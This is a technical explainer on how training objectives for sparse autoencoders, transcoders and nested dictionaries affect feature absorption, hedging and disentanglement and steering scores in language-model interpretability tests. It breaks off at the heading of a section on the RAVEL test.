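# How training objectives affect the disentanglement and steering scores of sparse dictionaries

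## Sparse dictionaries, steering vectors and interventions on activations

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers and computes with them. Few of these numbers mean anything to a person individually. A sparse dictionary is a trained encoder and decoder that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The most common type is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to reproduce its input. Researchers have also trained dictionaries for other goals. They judge the results partly by changing the part of the model's internal state that a dictionary links to a concept, then checking whether the model changes in that respect and no other.

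### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network alternates linear maps with simple non-linear ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of one of the linear maps, and its activation as its value on a given input. The activations of $n$ neurons form a vector in an $n$-dimensional activation space. Interpretability researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector at one point in the model on one token (a word or a piece of a word), and this vector is what they mean when they speak of editing an activation.

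In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each token starts out as an embedding vector, and every layer adds its output to a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input. Since layers pass information to each other only through the stream, an edit made halfway up can affect everything computed after it. The stream also has no special axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

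Inside a layer, the neuron axes are special because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Even so, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five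 in a pentagon, with some interference between them.

An example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows why rare features fit into a small space more easily. They put three colours in a plane, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue at $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. A dark red, made of one third of full red and nothing else, lands on $(1/3, 0)$. So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, which means the two can't be distinguished from the point alone. But if at most two of the three colours can occur together, salmon is ruled out and only dark red fits the point. Sparse dictionaries likewise assume that only a few of a language model's many possible features are present on any one token.

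### Encoding and decoding

An SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, produces a vector $z$ that usually has many more entries than $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in $z$ is a latent, and $z_i$ is the activation value of latent $i$. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, written $d_i$ below, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value.

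A dictionary's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. For *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The dictionaries' L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000, though most earlier work stays between 20 and 200. At the largest width and an L0 of 80, roughly one latent in 800 is active on a given token.

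The standard objective is to rebuild the activation with small squared error while keeping few latents active. In its basic form training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the second term adds up the latent values and stands in for a count of active latents. A larger $\lambda$ buys sparsity at the cost of accuracy. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, and a good value does not guarantee them: Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Nor can anyone check the latents against a list of the model's true features, because no such list exists, as Chanin notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Hence the indirect tests.

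### What an edit does to the reconstruction error

A dictionary never rebuilds an activation exactly. The part it misses is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Suppose a researcher changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$ and decodes. If the decoded vector simply replaces the activation, the model loses $e$ along with whatever the edit was supposed to change. The remedy is to add the error back:

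$$x' = (W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}}) + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z) = x + \sum_{i \in S}(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of edited latents. The constant cancels, and so does every latent outside $S$. What remains is the original activation plus a movement along the chosen decoder directions, and with no edit the model gets back exactly $x$. This works for any dictionary with a linear decoder, since the researcher has both $x$ and $\hat{x}$ in hand and can compute $e$ on the spot. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) contains the same derivation for a vision model, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies it to robot control.

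Suppose a dictionary with no constant terms reconstructs the two-dimensional activation $x = (4, 2)$. Latent 1 has direction $(1, 0)$ and value 3.5, and latent 2 has direction $(0, 1)$ and value 1.5. The reconstruction is $(3.5, 1.5)$, so the error is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Setting latent 1 to zero and decoding gives $(0, 1.5)$. This also changes the second coordinate from 2 to 1.5, even though latent 2 keeps its value. Adding the error back gives $(0.5, 2)$, which restores the second coordinate but leaves 0.5 in the first because the dictionary never captured that part.

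### Swapping, zeroing, adding and clamping

In an interchange intervention, a researcher sets part of a model's internal state to the value it takes on another input, then reads the new output. The part can be a whole activation, a subspace or a set of latents. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, learns such a subspace from labelled swaps. To intervene on latents, a researcher might, for example, run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and one about Paris, encode both city tokens, and set the chosen latents for Paris to their Tokyo values. If those latents encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

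The RAVEL test uses this swap, and Karvonen and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error when they run it. Adding the error back lowered their scores, often by about 0.02 on the score that averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving other attributes unchanged. This is plausibly because the error on Paris still holds traces of France that the latents missed, which counteract the swap. But leaving the error out makes training objectives harder to compare, because a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly can then disturb the model through its poor reconstruction as well as through the swap.

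Zeroing, also called zero ablation, sets $z'_i = 0$. If the error is kept, this subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation and has no effect on tokens where the latent was silent. Two SAEBench scores use zeroing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and both re-evaluate a classifier after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back for both scores. They regard zeroing as a harsher test than steering, since steering a few important latents may be enough to change what a model does, whereas zeroing removes a concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Any part of the concept in the error also survives, as the 0.5 did above.

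Researchers steer generated text by pushing the activation along a direction while the model writes. Several different methods are called steering with an SAE. Adding sets $x' = x + \alpha d_i$ for some strength $\alpha$. It involves no decoding, so the error is unchanged. Clamping fixes the latent at a target value $c$, which with the error kept gives $x' = x + (c - z_i)d_i$. In the example, clamping latent 1 at 10 moves the activation to $(10.5, 2)$, while adding 10 moves it to $(14, 2)$, because the effect of clamping depends on how active the latent already was. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamped latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering, mainly use addition. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the latent's value and then decode with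 no error term, so their result also depends on reconstruction quality.

### Difference-of-means directions

Steering does not need a dictionary. Given activations $H^+$ from examples that show a concept and $H^-$ from examples that do not, the difference-of-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

Suppose the examples with the concept have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 3)$, and those without it have $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The means are $(4, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, and their difference is $v = (3, 1)$. The unit vector in this direction is about $(0.95, 0.32)$. Adding twice this vector to the activation $(1, 0)$ gives about $(2.90, 0.63)$, which is closer to the examples with the concept.

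The calculation needs labels but no training. Wu and colleagues trace it to 2016 work on image generators, and researchers adopted it widely for language models from late 2023. Its weakness is that the direction picks up every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to the concept. In the example, suppose that only the first coordinate relates to the concept and the second records, say, how formal the text is. If the positive examples happen to be more formal, $v$ will contain some formality too.

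### A dictionary does not choose its own latents

A trained SAE is a list of thousands of unlabelled directions, so testing it on a concept such as "country" or "gender" first requires selecting the latents for that concept. This selection often relies on labels that were not used to train the SAE. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues learn a mask over the latents from 7,000 labelled examples, optimising it for the same two quantities that the test measures. For SCR and TPP, they train a probe (a linear classifier on activations) to recognise the concept, then select the latents that contribute most to its output. Wu and colleagues start from descriptions that another language model wrote for each latent.

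So a score depends on both the dictionary and how latents are selected from it, and the selection can matter a great deal. When Wu and colleagues selected latents using their labelled training data instead of the written descriptions, average accuracy at detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionaries, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering scores did not improve (0.157, compared with 0.165 using the descriptions, out of a possible 2), so latents that are good at recognising a concept need not be good at producing it.

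Arad and colleagues selected latents for the second ability. They amplified each latent on a neutral prompt, checked whether the words associated with its decoder direction became more likely, and discarded latents with little effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, again without retraining. The higher averages cover only the latents that passed the filter, so they are better evidence of what careful selection can achieve than of how well a typical latent steers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports gains from a different selection rule across five types of SAE.

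Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the gap between recognising and producing is general. Ordinary prompts vary activations along only some directions. Let $\zeta$ be an unexplored direction, perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and add to the model's response a term that grows along $\zeta$. This changes nothing on the observed activations, so every correlation stays the same. But the response to an edit $u$ shifts by $u \cdot \zeta$, which can be any number if $u$ leaves the explored directions. Correlations therefore cannot, in general, determine the effect of an edit.

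In practice, too, a latent's statistical rank can fail to predict its effect on the model's output. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. This example was chosen after the fact as an illustration, but across four pairs of model and SAE, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of the zeroings that had an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) adds that similar latents can steer about equally well but get very different statistical scores, so taking only the top few misses useful ones.

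The question is which changes to the training objective affect the scores more than latent selection, L0, width and measurement noise do. The evidence comes from three families of tests. In RAVEL, researchers swap one attribute of an entity and check that the others stay the same. In SCR and TPP, they zero the latents for one concept and see which classifiers become less accurate. In AxBench, they steer generated text towards a concept, and a language model grades the result.

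## What each training objective rewards

Most losses for training sparse dictionaries fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L} = D(\text{target},\ \text{output}) + \lambda\,S(z).$$

The first term measures how far the dictionary's output is from its target, and the second penalizes active latents. In the standard objective, the target is the activation $x$ itself, $D$ is squared error, and $S$ is the sum of the latent values, known as the L1 norm. Some designs, such as the TopK SAE, change only how the dictionary keeps active latents few, either through $S$ or through the activation function $\sigma$. The task is still to reconstruct $x$ from a few latents. Other designs, such as the Matryoshka SAE, change the task, either by changing the target or by requiring a good output at several dictionary sizes at once.

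### Six ways to keep latents few

The L1 penalty grows with the size of the latent values as well as the number of active latents. Suppose an activation consists of one feature of strength 1, lying along a latent's unit-length direction. If the latent has the value $z$, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the latent settles at 0.9, although 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This bias is called shrinkage. The penalty also needs a constraint on the decoder, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*. Without one, training could halve every latent value and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual constraint is that each decoder direction has length 1.

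The ReLU has its own problem with weak false alarms. Say a latent's input to the ReLU is 1.3 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.3 removes the false alarm but also cuts the true value to 1.0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold $\theta$ and leaves anything above it unchanged. With $\theta = 0.5$, the 0.3 becomes 0 and the 1.3 stays. They also charge for the number of active latents instead of their sizes:

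$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0.$$

The sparsity penalty counts active latents, so it gives the thresholds no useful gradient, because a small change in a threshold usually switches no latent on or off. Training therefore estimates the gradient of the average loss from activations close to the threshold. Each threshold settles where raising it slightly would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it would reduce the penalty. The encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient from the penalty, so they are trained only for reconstruction.

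A Gated SAE uses one set of encoder weights to decide which latents are on and another to set their values. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write its loss as

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\text{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2,$$

where $\pi$ holds the inputs to the on-off gate. The L1 penalty falls only on the gate, so it does not shrink the values that go into the reconstruction. The last term makes the gate's own values reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder, because the gate's on-off step would otherwise pass no training signal back. If the two sets of encoder weights are tied together, the result is equivalent to a JumpReLU.

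TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the $B \times K$ largest across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, BatchTopK replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, which makes it equivalent to a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents. P-annealing, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced, keeps the ReLU but changes the penalty to $\lambda\sum_i z_i^p$. Training starts at $p = 1$, the ordinary L1 penalty, and lowers $p$ to 0.2, adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the penalty's overall strength steady. As $p$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes about the same for every active latent, whatever its size.

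All six objectives reward the same thing, and the later ones correct much the same flaws, so there is little reason to expect large differences among them. A test on synthetic data, where the true features are known, supports this. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with some features correlated and others arranged in hierarchies, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored nearly the same on both reconstruction and finding the true features.

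### Why sparsity merges concepts

A sparse code represents concepts well only if separate concepts get separate latents, but the standard objective often rewards combining them. Suppose a model stores "Asia" along a unit vector $a$, and everything specific to Japan, including its language, along a perpendicular unit vector $j$. Text about another Asian country produces the activation $a$ (ignoring that country's own features), and text about Japan produces $a + j$, because Japan is in Asia.

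One dictionary has separate latents for the Asia direction $a$ and the Japan direction $j$. On Japan, both are active with value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Another dictionary keeps the Asia latent but gives its Japan latent the merged direction $(a + j)/\sqrt{2}$. On Japan, this latent takes the value $\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs $a + j$ by itself. The Asia latent stays off, so the L1 penalty is only about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the merged one has the lower total loss.

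The encoder can switch the Asia latent off on Japan by using the direction $a - j$ instead of $a$. The latent's activation is then 1 on the other Asian countries and $1 - 1 = 0$ on Japan. The latent still looks like an Asia latent to anyone reading the examples on which it fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this "feature absorption", in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

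They also proved that the loss falls all the way from no absorption to full absorption. Let $\delta$ be the share of the Asia direction that the Japan latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. Their proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions, so the merged latent costs 1 and the total on Japan is $2 - \delta$. With unit-length directions the total is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

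which is 2 at $\delta = 0$, about 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. It too falls at every step, so training has no partial merger at which to stop.

In the toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of the activations and the specific one in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the dictionary recovered both perfectly. When the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, absorption appeared, as in the example. Absorption was only partial when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

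Better sparsity mechanisms than L1 seem to strengthen the incentive to merge latents. Under the P-annealing penalty, two latents of value 1 add 2 to the loss for any $p$, while the merged latent adds $(\sqrt{2})^p$, which is 1.41 at $p = 1$ and 1.07 at $p = 0.2$. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, so merging lowers it from 2 to 1. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty to lower, but merging frees one of the $K$ places for reconstructing something else. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy BatchTopK dictionary, whose loss has no L1 term.

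The same thing happens in dictionaries trained on language models. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, they found a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only slightly aligned with "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing it reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

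Sparsity also causes two related effects, feature splitting and feature composition. In feature splitting, a latent in a narrow dictionary is replaced by several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. One Gemma dictionary, for example, has separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Splitting does little harm to an intervention as long as the researcher finds all the pieces. Feature composition is worse for attribute swaps. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes it as merging concepts that occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", even though neither implies the other. The attributes of a city nearly always occur together. If a city had four attributes in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, four separate latents would add 4 to the L1 penalty,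 while a single latent for the city would add 2. A wide enough dictionary can therefore lower its loss by storing Tokyo's country, continent and language in one latent, although a disentanglement test requires them to be separate.

### An attribute swap after absorption

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Japan in Europe but still give its language as Japanese. The new values come from a prompt about France, with activation $e + f$, where $e$ is "Europe" and $f$ is everything specific to France. The right result is $e + j$. Assume that France has absorbed Europe just as Japan has absorbed Asia. The table shows the activation after each swap.

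| Latents set to their values on France | One latent per direction | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Europe | $e + j$ (only the continent changes) | $a + j$ (nothing changes) |
| Japan and France | $a + f$ (only the language changes) | $e + f$ (both change) |

After absorption, the continent latents are zero on both prompts, so swapping them does nothing. Swapping the country latents changes the continent, but it also changes the language. No selection of latents gives $e + j$. RAVEL's Cause score is how often a swap changes the target attribute, and its Isolate score is how often the swap leaves the other attributes alone. Here a swap can score well on Cause or Isolate, but not both. Since reconstruction is perfect in both columns, neither keeping the reconstruction error nor using a more accurate dictionary would help.

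Chanin and colleagues ran a similar experiment to this one with first letters. They zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual value. Even with the best dictionaries, some words switched letters completely and others did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would any other cause of missed detections. Editing also worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with dictionaries of 65,000, which is consistent with absorption because the larger dictionaries showed more of it.

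### Matching the model's output

Squared error treats every direction in activation space as equally important, but the model does not use them all equally. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and compare the predictions:

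$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Here $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the reconstruction in place, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they are identical. For a small reconstruction error $e_r$ it behaves like a weighted squared error,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_r^{\top} G\,e_r,$$

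where the matrix $G$ records how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Take the activation $(3, 1)$, and suppose the first coordinate has no effect on the output. A standard dictionary pays 9 for leaving out the first coordinate and 1 for leaving out the second. With room for one latent it keeps the useless coordinate. An end-to-end dictionary pays nothing for dropping that one, so it keeps the other.

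Dictionaries trained end to end use far fewer active latents. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared a standard dictionary with an end-to-end one that degraded the model's predictions about equally. The standard dictionary had an L0 (the average number of latents active per token) of 69.4, and the end-to-end one had an L0 of 27.5. The end-to-end dictionary's directions were also less similar to their nearest neighbours, which suggests less feature splitting, but it took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

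Absorption, however, persists under the end-to-end loss, because nothing in that loss makes the Asia latent fire on Japan. The merged Japan latent reproduces $a + j$ exactly, so the model's output is unchanged and the KL term is zero. The sparsity term is still 1.41 with absorption, against 2 without it.

A more basic worry is that the dictionary's reconstruction could produce the right output by a different internal route, such as a transformation in a later layer that the original model never uses on such text. Braun and colleagues raised this themselves, and their measurements give it some support. Activations in later layers were much further from the original ones than with a standard dictionary, and two training runs that differed only in their random seed found quite different latents. Many sets of directions can evidently produce the same output, so finding one of them is only weak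 evidence that the model uses it.

Their remedy is to match the later layers as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2,$$

where $l$ is the dictionary's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the reconstruction. The loss still asks for no match at layer $l$ itself, so the dictionary can drop what later layers ignore. With this term, later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with a standard dictionary, different seeds found similar latents, and the L0 was 36.8 for slightly less damage to the predictions. Most of the saving therefore did not depend on an unusual route. That makes the version with later-layer matching the better test of whether it helps to train for what the model uses.

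The route matters more for edits than for reconstruction. End-to-end training teaches the directions to work together as a full replacement for the activation. Steering by addition adds one direction to an original activation, a combination that never occurred in training. A swap that decodes without adding back the reconstruction error is closer to the training conditions.

### Matching a layer's computation

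A transcoder changes both ends of the dictionary. It reads the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

A transcoder has the same architecture as a ReLU SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Transcoders were introduced to trace how latents in one layer feed those in another. Because a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct connection between two latents is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. This dot product is the same for every input.

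An SAE latent represents a direction present in the activation. A transcoder latent's encoder detects a condition, and its decoder direction is what the MLP adds to the residual stream when that condition holds. Suppose the stream at the word "Japan" already contains $a + j$, where $a$ is a direction for "in Asia" and $j$ is a direction for "Japan", and the MLP reads $j$ and adds $\ell$, a direction for "speaks Japanese". The transcoder needs a latent that reads $j$ and writes $\ell$, but it doesn't need one that writes $a$, because the MLP does not write $a$. Replacing the transcoder latents' values with those from "France" would therefore change the language but leave the continent in the stream.

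Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear shortcut from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The shortcut approximates the nearly linear part of the MLP, and the latents approximate the rest. This improves the fit, but the latents don't represent what passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, so editing them doesn't change that contribution. Comparing this design with the original transcoder also doesn't isolate the shortcut's effect, because Dunefsky and colleagues used a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

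Training a transcoder to predict an MLP's output still rewards absorption. If the MLP writes one output for every Asian country and an additional one for Japan, merging the two into one latent for Japan improves sparsity as much as it does in an SAE. Paulo and colleagues observed that transcoders can show as much absorption as SAEs, though their measurements were noisy. They also could not apply SAEBench's concept erasure tests to transcoders, because those tests need latents that represent everything in the residual stream at a given position.

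### Reconstructing at several sizes

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, go after absorption directly. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors at several cut-off sizes $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nested}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $S_m$ is their penalty. Bussmann and colleagues use BatchTopK for their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, which removes the penalty term.

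Take the smallest possible case, with two latents and cut-offs at 1 and 2. Suppose the Asia latent comes first. On Japan, with separate latents, the first one alone reconstructs $a$ and misses $j$, an error of 1. With absorption the Asia latent is off, so the first cut-off reconstructs nothing and the error is $\|a + j\|^2 = 2$. The full dictionary has no error either way. The L1 costs at the two cut-offs add up to 3 for separate latents and to 1.41 for absorption. The totals are

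$$1 + 3\lambda \quad\text{(separate)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 + 1.41\lambda \quad\text{(absorbed)}.$$

Absorption now lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. In the standard loss, a penalty that large would shrink a latent of strength 1 by almost a third. With ordinary penalties, the small prefix makes the Asia latent fire on Japan.

The objective also favours putting the general latent first. If 20% of activations represent Asia without Japan and 5% represent Japan, putting the Asia latent first leaves an average error of 0.05 at the first cut-off. Putting the merged Japan latent first would leave an error of 0.20 if it fired only on Japan. General concepts cover more of the data, so they tend to move to earlier positions. In a toy model with a tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that the general latents of a standard dictionary stopped firing whenever a more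 specific one fired, while those of a nested dictionary stayed active.

The protection works only if a cut-off falls between the general latent and the specific one. Otherwise, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, and the training incentive is the same as it would be without cut-offs. Typical cut-offs are far apart. One set of Gemma dictionaries has them at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, so "Asia" and "Japan" could easily end up in the same group.

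### Feature hedging

The first latent in the example had to reconstruct $a + j$ without help, and its squared error is lower with a little Japan mixed into Asia. With the same rates, 20% and 5%, a latent that reads and writes along $a$ leaves an average squared error of 0.05, while the best single direction, about $0.97a + 0.23j$, leaves 0.038. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this effect feature hedging and reports the same mixture, roughly one part Japan to four parts Asia, in a one-latent dictionary trained on these rates.

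Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, whereas absorption comes from sparsity. Hedging requires only that two features be correlated and that the dictionary have a latent for one but no room for the other. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing one. Absorption increases with width, but training a narrower dictionary to reduce it increases hedging. The inner levels of a nested dictionary are very narrow dictionaries, which is why *Feature Hedging* treats nesting as trading absorption for hedging.

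The same paper measures hedging in language-model dictionaries by making two copies of a trained dictionary, adding 64 latents to one, and training both further on the same text. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents now represent, their directions should move more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. They did at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. Standard dictionaries therefore hedge too, so nesting should be judged by how much hedging it adds.

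Hedging probably damages a swap less than absorption does. On Japan, the hedged latent above takes the value 1.20, and zeroing it removes $1.17a + 0.28j$, which is the continent, with some overshoot, and a little over a quarter of what is specific to Japan. Zeroing the Asia latent after absorption removes nothing. But absorption affects particular pairs of concepts, while hedging can add a little noise to almost every latent.

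Absorption subtracts some of $j$ from the Asia latent's encoder, while hedging adds some. *Feature Hedging* balances the two faults by multiplying each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made them nearly cancel. Different features need different weights, so no single setting can fix a whole dictionary, but moderate weighting improved several SAEBench scores.

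Nesting seems to help more than it hurts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested dictionaries on artificial data with four times as many true features as the dictionaries had latents, which made hedging likely to do harm. Nested dictionaries still found the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their best F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was about 0.88, well below the 0.97 that supervised classifiers reached on the same activations. The test favours SAEs in general because its features are linear directions by design, and it favours nesting in particular because it includes the kind of hierarchy that nesting is meant for.

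### Predictions for the scores

The losses imply different test results. The table gives predictions, not measurements, for each type of dictionary relative to a ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty, using the same width, L0 and method of selecting latents.

| Change to the standard objective | Cause | Isolate | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing | slightly higher | same or slightly lower | same |
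| End-to-end | uncertain | higher if the swap leaves out the error | uncertain |
| End-to-end with later-layer matching | same | higher if the swap leaves out the error | slightly higher |
| Transcoder | lower | higher, but for a poor reason | slightly higher |
| Skip transcoder | lower still | higher, but for a poor reason | slightly higher |
| Nested | higher for general attributes | higher | same or slightly lower |

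Removing shrinkage lets a swap move the activation by the full amount, which should raise the Cause score a little. It does not help separate attributes, and the count-based penalties reward mergers more strongly than L1 does. Shrinkage should not affect steering scores, because steering strength is adjustable.

End-to-end dictionaries have an advantage at preserving the attributes that a swap isn't meant to change, but only if the swap leaves out the reconstruction error. Those attributes then have to survive decoding, which is what end-to-end training is designed to ensure. If the swap keeps the error, the advantage may even reverse, because these dictionaries reconstruct the activation at their own layer poorly, so the error contains much of the information about the original entity. The Cause score is harder to predict, because training rewards a continent latent only to the extent that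 continents affect predictions in ordinary text, whereas RAVEL tests for them directly. Directions with a strong effect on the output should steer well, but only if that effect doesn't depend on an unusual path through the network. The version that also matches later-layer activations should therefore steer better.

Transcoder swaps leave in place everything that was already in the residual stream. Because the edit changes so little, Cause should be low and Isolate should be high. RAVEL's Disentangle score averages the two, which only partly prevents a high Isolate score from being mistaken for success, since an edit with no effect would still score 0.5. In steering, transcoder directions at least have the advantage that the model itself adds them to the residual stream for later layers to use.

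Nesting is the only change that addresses the reason the swap fails, so it should have the clearest effect on the Cause and Isolate scores. How much each score improves depends on how latents are selected. A selection method that puts heavy weight on changing the continent will pick the country latents in an absorbing dictionary, which keeps Cause from falling but lowers Isolate.

By the same argument, nested dictionaries should show no such gain in steering. Absorption impairs the Asia latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction at exactly $a$, and steering by addition uses only the decoder. Hedging does alter the decoder, so a nested dictionary could steer slightly worse towards a general concept. If nested dictionaries steered much better than standard ones, the cause would have to be something other than reduced absorption.

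## Swapping attributes between entities: the RAVEL test and supervised methods

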